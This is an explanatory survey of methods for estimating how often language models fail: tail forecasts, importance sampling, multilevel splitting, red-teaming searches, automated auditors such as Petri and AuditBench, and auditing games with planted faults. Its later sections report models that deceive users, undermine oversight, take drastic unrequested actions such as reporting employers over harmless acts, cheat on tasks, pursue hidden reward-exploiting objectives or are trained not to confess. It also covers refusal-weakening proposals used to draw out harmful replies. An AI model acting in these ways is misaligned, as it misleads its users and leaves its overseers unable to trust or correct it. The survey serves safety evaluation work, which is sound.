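None of these experiments extrapolated by much more than a factor of 1,000, because the researchers had to measure the actual result to check each forecast. Going from 1,000 inputs to a billion takes six tenfold steps, about twice as many as in their longest test. That is a bigger increase than the researchers imply when they suggest that a forecast for billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot.

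### Why forecasts run high or low

Schwarzer and Niekum explain why the forecasts tend to be too high even when the tail is perfectly straight. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 inputs as a one-in-1,000 input. Sometimes it is a one-in-10,000 input that turned up by luck, and such cases pull the average rarity, on a logarithmic scale, to about one in 1,780. Lower-ranked inputs are closer to their assumed positions, so the fitted line is too steep. The average forecast for a hundredfold extrapolation would be right for a deployment about 4.6 times as large as the real one, and for a thousandfold extrapolation, nearly ten times as large. This fits Jones and colleagues' observation that their overestimates grew with the length of the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the average bias but not the scatter.

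If the tail isn't straight, the forecast can be too high or too low, and the error can easily exceed this built-in margin. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven open models, from 270 million to 32 billion weights, on real prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Forecasts from 44 prompts were too low for every model. At the deployment size where each model's forecasts did worst, the real maximum was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size.

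This is a harsh test, because 44 prompts is fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used and the range is based on each model's worst result. But larger samples did not reliably fix the problem. A related check on one of these models used the same kind of score and a tenfold extrapolation throughout. Its average forecast was too low from 1,000 prompts, slightly too high from 5,000 and much too high from 25,000. If the tail were straight, the average error would have stayed about the same.

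*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how hard it is to check the shape of the tail before relying on the line. The tail index, which describes this shape, is zero for a Gumbel tail, positive for a heavy one and negative for one with an upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a small model's inputs seemed to raise the index of its toxicity scores by 0.28, and a standard test of fit found nothing wrong. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

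The pilot estimated the index from the 100 highest scores. The formula Zhou uses would give an estimate from ten scores a margin of error of roughly 0.6 either way, which is too wide to tell a heavy tail from a bounded one. Jones and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming the tail's shape, but their ten scores can't show whether the assumption is right.

Zhou's results support rescaling probabilities before fitting anything. The raw toxicity scores, which can't exceed 1, produced an apparent index of 0.9 to 1.2. After a logarithmic transformation that removes this limit, the four models' estimates fell between −0.18 and 0, close to a Gumbel tail. However, these were scores for single outputs, not elicitation probabilities.

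### A trigger that the sample gives no hint of

The forecast works when dangerous inputs resemble other inputs that cause failures less often. If one phrasing of a request causes a failure half the time, similar phrasings may cause one in 100 tries or one in 10,000, and a small sample will probably contain some of these phrasings.

Now suppose a model has no such gradation. It always fails on inputs that contain a particular string, which appears in one input in a million. Inputs that nearly match the string are no riskier than the rest, and failure on all of these other inputs is extremely unlikely. The riskiest of 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻¹², and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Extending the line to 10 million inputs gives a worst-query risk of about 0.000015. The true value is almost certainly 1, because about ten of those inputs will contain the string.

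A better curve wouldn't help. A second model could be identical except that it handles the string safely. A sample of 1,000 inputs has a 99.9% chance of missing the string, and if it does, the two models produce exactly the same scores. Any method that relies only on those scores must then give both models the same forecast, which will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

Schwarzer and Niekum give the general formula. If a dangerous kind of input makes up a share ε of all uses, the chance that a sample of m misses it and a deployment of N includes it is:

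(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

This is close to 1 whenever ε is far below 1/m and far above 1/N, which is the range of rare failures the forecast is meant to cover. They tested a milder case in an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a sample of 44 usually contained none. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of more than 50.

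A low forecast is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the tester has some reason to think that the risk of this kind of failure changes gradually from one input to another. A high forecast is more useful because it points to particular inputs the developer can examine before release.

The forecast also assumes that inputs come from the same distribution before and after release. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the password sample only from the mildest family of prompts and the deployment set from the others, the typical error grew to several thousandfold. A tester who knows the most the distribution could change can allow for it. For example, if inputs above any high score are at most five times as common after release, the tester can forecast for five times as many uses, provided the line itself is accurate. Attackers who adapt to the model are unlikely to stay within such a limit.

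Finally, evaluators have to specify a behaviour before they can measure its probability. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment that severe, and then added tests for those behaviours. Even when a behaviour has been specified, a score that covers only part of each reply can miss it. In a version of the password game with a larger model, Schwarzer and Niekum scored only the first fragment of each reply. When they sampled 8,064 full replies, the model leaked the password in 388 of them, and in 170 of those it did so only after the first fragment.

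### Training a model to be forecastable

Since the shape of the tail depends on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small sample and a large mock deployment, use the sample to forecast the deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast error.

A model can become more predictable by becoming more likely to fail. In one run without safeguards, the forecasts improved while the highest chance of leaking a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The researchers then blocked the training signal wherever it would raise a prompt's risk. With this restriction, the forecasts' squared error fell about 60-fold in the main password experiment, and the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

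After the researchers' first attempts on real toxic prompts, most of the models' replies consisted of asterisks. A gentler version left ordinary replies intact and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. All the models had at most 8 billion weights, and the researchers tested them only on kinds of prompt that had also appeared in training. A trigger missing from the training prompts could therefore remain after training and also be missing from the forecast.

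## Sampling that favours failures and corrects for it

Forecasts from extreme values rely on an assumption about how risk changes across untested inputs. A tester can avoid that assumption by counting actual failures, but this takes a very large test when failures are rare. The relative error of a directly sampled failure rate is about 1/√(np), where n is the number of trials and p is the failure rate. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million trials if the failure rate is one in a million.

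Two established methods reduce the amount of testing needed by making failures common during the test and correcting for this afterwards. Importance sampling draws cases from a distribution in which failures are frequent, then gives each failure less weight. Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of milder events, each fairly common among the cases that reached the previous one.

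### Reweighting the failures

Let P(x) be the probability of x in ordinary use, where x may be an input or a reply, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure rate is the sum of P(x) · h(x) over every possible x. Now take another distribution Q, known as the proposal, and multiply and divide each term by Q(x):

p = Σ P(x) · h(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over samples from Q, so the tester can estimate it by drawing n samples from Q, adding up the weights P(x)/Q(x) of those that fail, and dividing by n. If every possible failure has some chance of appearing under Q, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be correct on average over many repetitions of the test.

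Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000. In 500 ordinary samples, the tester expects 0.05 failures, and about 95% of such tests contain none. A proposal that fails 20% of the time produces about 100. It makes failures 2,000 times as common, so if it raises the probability of every failure equally, each one has a weight of 1/2,000:

100 × (1/2,000) / 500 = 0.0001

The relative error is about 9%. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million trials to do as well.

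Real proposals raise the probability of some failures more than others, so the weights differ. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show how this adds to the error. Their result amounts to:

(relative error)² = (1 − r + v) / (r · n)

Here r is the share of the proposal's samples that fail, and v is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their average. In the example, v is zero. If the standard deviation of the weights were equal to their average, the error would rise from 9% to 13%. If it were ten times the average, the error would be 100%, even though the test still produced 100 failures.

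The best proposal would draw only failures, in the same proportions as in ordinary use. Every sample would then have a weight of exactly p, so a single sample would give p. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing p, but it shows what a good one should look like.

Long replies make it hard to keep the weights similar, because a reply's weight is the product of the ratios for all its fragments. If the original model gives each of 1,000 fragments a probability 2% higher than the proposal does, the reply's weight is about 400 million.

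### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Multilevel splitting requires a score that rises as a case gets closer to failure. For a simulated car, the score might rise as the gap to the nearest pedestrian shrinks. With six thresholds, of which L₆ marks an actual failure:

P(score ≥ L₆) = P(score ≥ L₁) · P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) · … · P(score ≥ L₆ | score ≥ L₅)

The tester starts with a batch of ordinary cases, sets L₁ at the score that the top 10% reach, and discards the rest. The tester then makes a new batch by copying the survivors with small random changes, rejecting any change that takes a case below L₁ and accepting the others by a rule that keeps the cases above L₁ in their ordinary proportions. The top 10% of the new batch determine L₂, and so on. After six steps that each keep the top 10%, the batch has reached an event with a probability of one in a million.

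If each batch contains N independent cases, the squared relative error of one step is 0.9/(0.1 · N), or 9/N. Over six steps the squared errors add up to about 54/N. For an overall relative error of 10%, N must be 5,400, so the whole test takes about 32,000 trials instead of 100 million. Real tests need more trials because altered copies resemble the cases they came from, so each adds less information than an independent case would.

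Many failures have no natural score. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data. The agent either deletes the data or doesn't, and in most harmless sessions the tester can't tell how close it came. The ideal score would be the probability that a session will end in deletion, given everything that has happened so far. But at the start of the session, that probability is the failure rate the tester is trying to find.

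Physicists and engineers used both methods long before anyone applied them to learned software. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues (2018) used the failures of less-trained versions of an agent to choose test situations for the final version. Stefan Webb and colleagues (2019) applied multilevel splitting to image classifiers, and other researchers used similar techniques to estimate crash rates in simulated driving.

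### When the input varies

To calculate an input's weight, a tester has to know how likely the input is in ordinary use, but nobody can calculate the probability that a user will type a particular message. Oversampling a log of real conversations avoids this problem, because the weights then depend only on how the developer selected the conversations. Studies of inputs too rare to appear in a log have used artificial distributions instead.

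Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set the problem that later work builds on. They fed random fragments of text, such as English words or pieces of Python code, to very small language models with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often each model's top choice for the next fragment would be a given target fragment. To find the true rates, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions, and they selected targets with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. A one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the lowest "true" rates are rough too.

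Each estimation method could use up to 65,536 runs, usually too few for direct sampling to find a single case. The importance-sampling methods calculated which changes to an input would make the target more likely, and drew inputs accordingly. One method adjusted each position in the input separately. The other adapted a program for finding jailbreaks to explore whole inputs. It did better on the larger models, probably because combinations of fragments matter more in them.

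Wu and Hilton compared these methods with activation extrapolation, which records the network's internal values, or activations, on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would be extreme enough to produce the target, without searching for inputs that do. The more accurate version splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real sets into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

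Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat direct sampling. Wu and Hilton still argue for more work on activation extrapolation because of how developers could use its estimates in training. If an estimated failure probability depends smoothly on a model's weights, a developer can adjust the weights to lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, in which developers already find inputs that fail and train on them. Activation extrapolation needs no failing inputs, so it could let developers also train against failures that no search can find.

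They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that gives one particular hash is infeasible, but its probability can be estimated as one in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. Estimates made from a network's weights without any sampling take the same idea further. But if the estimate depends on a false assumption, such as independence, training may lower the estimate without lowering the true rate. The extrapolation methods' poorer results make this a practical concern.

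Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied multilevel splitting to the same small models. Text is hard to change by small amounts, so they changed the activations instead. Their score was the target fragment's lead over its closest competitor, which is negative until the model outputs the target. For the rarest targets, importance sampling over inputs often found no triggering input and estimated zero. Splitting mostly avoided this, but it draws activations from a fitted distribution, which may include combinations that no real input would produce.

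The best method in their comparison depended on the cost of underestimating. For a true rate p and an estimate p̂, Wu and Hilton had scored errors as:

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The penalty on this scale is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate but only 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. Activation extrapolation beat splitting by this measure because it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. When Parulekar and Liu penalised the two kinds of error about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer one. A tester trying to rule out a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate, even if its typical estimate is less accurate.

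This formula gives an estimate of zero an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton handled this by fitting a correction to each method's estimates, using the known true rates. Parulekar and Liu object that a tester would not have those rates, so the accuracy that Wu and Hilton report is probably better than anyone could achieve in practice.

Larger models can have failures concentrated enough for importance sampling to work well. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three models and took the majority answer from several attempts, which filters out most one-off mistakes. In a problem about golf balls, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In another problem, 81% of the failures by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite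 involved the number 35, which the model repeatedly failed to multiply correctly by 43.

Kim and colleagues found these patterns with the cross-entropy method, which starts by drawing all names and numbers equally often, then over ten rounds increasingly favours the values that appear in failures. The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on one problem. On every other problem the saving was at most about 17-fold, and in some cases there was none. Savings were generally larger when each majority vote used more attempts, because this left mainly the failures that recur on the same inputs.

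These savings include only settings in which the 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time. Kim and colleagues could check this because they had already tested the models exhaustively, but a tester who doesn't know the true rate could not. Most of the failure rates they measured were between one in 10,000 and one in 100, which is higher than the one in 100,000 that "five nines" means. The method also has to draw some failures before it can shift its sampling toward them. At a rate of one in a million, ten rounds of 100,000 samples would have a 37% chance of containing no failures, in which case the proposal distribution would never change.

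In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting on models they could only query. They created prompts by randomly selecting 40 fragments from a small model's vocabulary, so the prompts were unlike anything a user would normally type. One failure they studied was a runaway reply of at least 20,000 fragments, so they used the reply's length as the score.

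For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 replies had at least 878 fragments. The next two thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118. In the last batch, about a third of replies reached 20,000, which gave an estimate of:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

The test took 3,700 replies. Direct sampling with the same number would have produced about one runaway reply on average, too few for a useful estimate.

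Eshra and colleagues caution that such figures do not estimate how often a failure happens in real use. When they changed the small model that supplied the vocabulary, some estimates changed by a factor of up to 100. In the Claude tests, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, another sign that these prompts are far from normal traffic. The researchers compared the estimates with direct sampling in four settings and found that they agreed, but the researchers make no claim about accuracy at much lower failure rates.

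### When the output varies

Importance sampling suits rare outputs better because a language model's probabilities determine how likely each reply is. A tester who can access those probabilities can calculate every weight exactly, even for a real user's prompt. The result is the elicitation probability of that one prompt.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows that checking one reply per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. The paper tests five models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next token, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when 10,000 replies were sampled per request. The figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%.

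The grader may have flagged some of these answers by mistake, but probably not most of them. Even if every flag on Olmo's replies was wrong, the grader's error rate would be only about one in 50,000, too low to explain the result for Llama. Still, the grader could make more mistakes on Llama's replies than on Olmo's.

To build a proposal, the researchers altered activations associated with refusal so that the model refused less often. A stronger alteration produced more harmful replies but also more uneven weights. One way to limit the unevenness was to let the altered model write only the opening and have the original model finish the reply. Everything after the opening then has the same probability under the proposal and the original model, so only the opening affects the weight. The researchers used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

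This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The researchers compared the estimates with 10,000 directly sampled replies per request. At a rate of one in 10,000, those replies would include only one harmful reply on average, and the researchers excluded requests that produced none. They also report estimates as low as five in a trillion, which are too small for this comparison to check.

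An accurate estimate for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different one. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted a method from statistical physics that uses a whole family of proposals. They studied a model with 8 million weights, trained on children's stories, and asked how often it would write something very hard to read. If φ(x) is a readability score that rises with difficulty, each proposal draws a story x in proportion to:

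P(x) · e^(−λφ(x))

A λ of zero gives ordinary stories, and more negative values favour harder ones. To sample from a proposal, the researchers cut a story at a random point, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that depends on λ. They reweight the samples from all the proposals and combine them. Moderately biased samples connect ordinary stories to extreme ones, much as the intermediate thresholds do in splitting.

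This method changes an existing reply one step at a time, so it may never reach a kind of failure that looks very different from the replies it has already found. Yang and colleagues report that it found no events rarer than about one in 100,000 in their comparison. They developed a competing method, but they knew the true probabilities independently.

Their own method trains a modified copy of the model to produce the event more often. A penalty limits how far the copy moves from the original, and the researchers adjust the penalty during training according to how uneven the weights have become. Training requires a measurable signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, but it doesn't require examples of the event. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting files, the signal could be the probability of the delete command, even though many sessions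 that contain the command would not be failures.

Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. The family of events that was easiest to verify involved the presence of particular fragments. For events in this family rarer than one in 10 million, the average saving was more than 800-fold, even counting training. With 128 samples per estimate on the 2019 model GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is impressive for a one-in-100-million event, but it is a wide margin for a release decision.

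| Study | What varies | Model size | Smallest rate checked | Saving over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs | 1 to 4 layers | About 10⁻⁹ | No ratio; 65,536 runs per estimate |
| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs, through activations | 1 to 4 layers | About 10⁻⁹ | No ratio; same test as above |
| Kim and colleagues | Inputs | 7 and 20 billion weights, one undisclosed | About 10⁻⁴ | Up to 156-fold, often 1- to 10-fold |
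| Eshra and colleagues | Inputs | 7 to 30 billion weights, two undisclosed | Four settings only | No ratio; 200 to 3,700 replies per estimate |
| *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* | Outputs | 1 to 14 billion weights | About 10⁻⁴ | 10- to 20-fold |
| Dorman and colleagues | Outputs | 8 million weights | Rarest events unverified | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Outputs | 120 million and 2.6 billion weights | About 10⁻⁹ | Over 800-fold on average below 10⁻⁷, in one family |

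The efficiency gains are not directly comparable, because direct sampling needs more samples as events get rarer. The checks at probabilities down to one in a billion all involve small models and simple events, such as the appearance of a particular fragment. For harmful replies from larger models, the checks stop at about one in 10,000.

### Failures that the proposal misses

A proposal can make one kind of failure common and leave another almost impossible to find. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 10 in 100,000 uses, made up of 2 failures of kind A and 8 of kind B. The proposal produces A in 20% of its samples but B in only one in 10 million.

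A test of 500 samples will then contain about 100 failures, almost certainly all of kind A. Each has a weight of 0.0001, so the estimate is 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate. The weights are all equal and the calculated error is only 9%, so nothing in the results suggests a problem.

About one test in 20,000 will include a failure of kind B. That failure has a weight of 800, so the test's estimate of the failure rate will be 1.6, which is impossible for a probability. Such estimates make the method unbiased, because they raise the average over all possible tests to exactly one in 10,000. A tester who runs a single test will almost always get the low figure.

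Running the test again with the same proposal will usually give the same wrong answer. Yang and colleagues point out that the observed weights cannot show that the proposal covers unobserved failures. Their training process could make this worse, since it may favour the easiest ways of producing an event and make the others rarer. An estimate of zero, which Parulekar and Liu often saw from input searches, is an obvious sign of trouble. The error is harder to notice when a proposal finds some of the failures, because the estimate is then plausible.

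Multilevel splitting has the same weakness. Suppose one unusual kind of prompt causes endless replies, but similar prompts get short ones. The first batch will probably contain some of the similar prompts but none of the unusual kind, and a tester who keeps only the prompts with the longest replies will discard the similar ones. The later batches then lead to other kinds of runaway reply, and the final estimate omits the kind caused by the unusual prompts.

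Kim and colleagues mix ordinary samples into the proposal as a safeguard. If ordinary samples make up 10% of the total, no weight can exceed 10, which prevents estimates as extreme as 1.6. But in the example, a test of 500 samples would still have only a 0.4% chance of including a failure of kind B. From the 50 ordinary samples alone, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that unfamiliar failures occur in fewer than about 6% of uses. To establish a much lower limit without trusting the proposal, the tester would need about as many ordinary samples as direct sampling requires.

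A high estimate is more trustworthy than a low one. Because the estimate is unbiased and can't be negative, it exceeds 20 times the true rate in at most 5% of tests. Dividing it by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower bound on the failure rate, however poor the proposal is. A developer needs an upper bound to claim that a failure is rare enough, and no similar calculation gives one.

Testers can still look for gaps by building proposals in different ways and comparing their estimates. If two estimates differ greatly, at least one proposal has probably missed some failures. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both may have missed the same ones. When the failures are rare outputs, testers can also check a failing reply found by other means, such as a user's report. They can calculate its weight even if the proposal never produced it. If that weight is far larger than those in the test, the proposal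 samples that kind of reply too rarely, and the estimate may be much too low.

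## Searching for failures, and what an empty search shows

Importance sampling favours inputs that are likely to cause failures, but the tester knows how strongly it favours them and can correct for this. In red-teaming, a person or program tries whatever seems most likely to make the system fail. One confirmed failure proves that the system can fail, but not how often, because nobody can calculate how likely the red-teamer was to try that input.

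Suppose a red-teamer gets a medical chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose on the 200th attempt. The red-teamer used earlier attempts to choose later ones, so this doesn't mean the chatbot fails once in every 200 ordinary uses. The developer could check how often similar questions appear in real traffic. If they make up one in 10,000 uses and the chatbot answers half of them dangerously, the overall failure rate is at least one in 20,000. It could be much higher, because the search may have missed other kinds of failure.

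### Paying people to break a classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used searches to try to build a system that almost never failed. They chose the simple task of adding one sentence to a story without injuring any of the characters. One language model wrote the sentences. A second model, the classifier, estimated the chance that each one contained an injury and blocked the risky ones. Contractors then looked for passages describing an injury that the classifier would let through, and the researchers trained the classifier on those passages.

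The researchers made the classifier very cautious. It blocked any passage to which it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. Readers still rated the results about as highly as unfiltered sentences. The researchers also gave some contractors a tool that suggested changes of wording:

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
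| Injuries missed in 100,033 random passages | 2 | 2 |
| Average search time per failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average search time per failure, without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Someone reading random passages would have had to read about 50,000 to find one that the original classifier missed, while a contractor with the tool could find one in 13 minutes. Training doubled the search time but did not visibly change the failure rate on random passages. The test could hardly have detected a change, since two misses in 100,033 passages are compatible with any rate up to about 6 in 100,000. A longer search time is therefore poor evidence that ordinary users will see fewer failures.

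Later that year, Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), gave a more sober account in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. He conceded that the team fell well short of its aim, a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. Some of the remaining failures were blatant. For example, the classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10% for a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. A colleague using the tool took about 40 minutes to write it.

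The contractors had been told to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they mostly submitted borderline cases, and the classifier had not trained on failures as blatant as this one. dmz also suspects that it had partly learned to recognise signs of the contractors' attacks, in which case the longer search times exaggerate the improvement. But he doesn't conclude that adversarial training can't work, because the classifier was small and the team updated it only once while collecting attacks made with the tool.

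### From contractors to automated investigators

Ziegler and colleagues also tried and failed to train a language model to do the contractors' job. Three years later, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) used language models for this kind of search in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has trained such agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behaviour. According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*, Transluce has also proposed a way to calculate a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses show the behaviour. The true rate may be far above that bound.

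Those agents look for a behaviour that someone has already described. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is more exploratory. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, and a language model, the auditor, acts it out. In one example, the auditor poses as a partner at a wealth-management firm and plants a file showing that the firm will soon steer every client into risky investments. The auditor invents the users, files and tools, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. Another model, the judge, then scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user.

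Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 scenario descriptions. The models sometimes deceived users, undermined oversight or helped with misuse. Some also reported their supposed employers for wrongdoing, even when the acts were harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models were partly responding to the kind of story they seemed to be in.

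The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because they depend on the mix of scenarios. If 10% of the scenarios give a model a chance to deceive someone, at most about 10% of the transcripts will contain deception, and doubling the number of such scenarios could nearly double the rate of deception. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which expanded the list to 181 scenarios, describes this mix as "largely arbitrary".

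The same update shows how changes to the scenarios can alter the results. Anthropic made them more realistic to reduce evaluation awareness, which fell by a median of 47% across its Claude models. Several models also took fewer drastic, unrequested actions. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that this was probably because the opportunities for misbehaviour now came later, among ordinary material, and some models overlooked them. A lower score here doesn't mean that the models would behave better if they noticed the opportunity.

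Making an audit more realistic doesn't always change the result. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their measure of how easily the audits could pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) combines search with replay by having an auditor continue a real, public coding session for several turns. This gives the audit a realistic start without private data.

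*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion to Petri that measures one named behaviour. Bloom generates many scenarios meant to provoke the behaviour, acts them out, and reports the share in which a judge scores it at 7 or more out of 10. This share depends heavily on how the scenarios are generated and acted out, even though it looks like a failure rate. In one test, the researchers compared an ordinary model with one instructed to become more and more peppy during a conversation. The two models' scores differed by about six points with most of the models that acted out the scenarios, but by only one point with GPT-5. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody generally knows how common a behaviour is in the models they test.

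People still run searches themselves, particularly when agents have access to real accounts and tools. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email, file storage and control of a computer. The eleven resulting case studies include agents obeying people who weren't their owners. Like Petri's transcripts, they show what can go wrong but not how often.

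Some searches are not meant to estimate how often failures occur. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, it looked for the most concerning actions the models might attempt, and deliberately did not consider how likely they were to get the opportunity in real life.

### What searches have found and missed

Automated searches have found behaviour that developers thought important enough to report. One of Anthropic's auditing agents found several of the behaviours described in the safety document for Claude 4, including a "spiritual bliss" state that the model tended to drift into. This state was surprising, but finding it is not an example of a search preventing serious harm.

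Anthropic presents some later simulated failures as early warnings and cites the widely reported MJ Rathbun incident as a warning sign from real use. The incident's resemblance to the simulated failures makes the simulations more credible. But a search would count as a successful forecast only if it found a specific failure in a specific model before users did.

Anthropic reports that Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, yet the company's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in its later cybersecurity incidents. The public record probably makes searches look worse than they are, since a failure that a developer finds and repairs before release never causes an incident. But outsiders can't count those repairs, so they need another way to estimate how many faults a search finds.

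### Planting faults to measure a search

Software engineers have long used fault seeding to estimate how many faults testing has missed. They add faults to a program and see how many the testers find. Suppose they plant 20, and the testers find 16 of them along with eight natural faults. If natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found about 80% of the natural faults too, so the program had about ten and about two remain. If natural faults are harder to find and the testers found only 40% of them, there were about 20, and about 12 remain.

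Researchers have adapted the idea to language models in auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden fault and ask others to find it. In a 2025 game run by Anthropic, four teams of researchers investigated a model with a hidden objective, which involved exploiting flaws in the way training rewarded it. Three teams found the objective, but with only four teams, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The teams couldn't play again, because they now knew the answer.

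A language model can play repeatedly because each run starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated investigator solved the same game in 13% of its attempts and tended to stick to its first ideas. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Another agent, built for broad red-teaming, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

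All of those investigations involved few faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses in each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

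| Tools available to the investigator | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat, plus a version of the target altered to be more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many generated openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many generated prompts for the target to write as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many generated texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

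Extra information sometimes made the investigator worse. The "honest" version of the target often reported faults it did not have, and the investigator wasted time on them. With Petri's summaries, the investigator found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 by chat alone. But it found a behaviour involving animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, because it relied on the summaries instead of exploring for itself. In another case, the summaries directly described a model's rising enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

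The training method mattered about as much as the tools. The easiest models to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received milder training against confessing to it. Their average detection rate across the tools was 51.3%, compared with 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and had received stronger training against confessing. For these models, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

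These rates also depend on what counts as finding a fault. In a real audit, nobody can tell an investigator which of its ten guesses is right. *Distill to Detect* (2026) used a stricter rule for models with hidden preferences. The final report had to name the preference, such as a liking for owls, and "the model seems biased" counted as a miss. However, the investigators still knew what kind of fault to look for.

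### What an empty search shows

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain kind of fault, and a search that detects 80% of such faults finds nothing. Among 1,000 models like this, 300 would have the fault. The search would catch 240 of those and miss 60. It would also find nothing in the 700 models without the fault, assuming it never raises a false alarm. Of the 760 models with an empty search, 60 would have the fault, or about 8%.

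If the search detects only 30% of such faults, perhaps because real ones are subtler than planted ones, it misses 210 of the 300. The chance that a fault remains is then 210 in 910, or 23%. In general, if π is the chance of a fault before the search and d is the detection rate, the chance afterwards is:

π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

The best set of tools and the hardest group of models in AuditBench give two further detection rates to try:

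| Detection rate | Chance of a fault remaining, from 30% | From 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 2% |
| 58% (best tools) | 15% | 4% |
| 30% | 23% | 7% |
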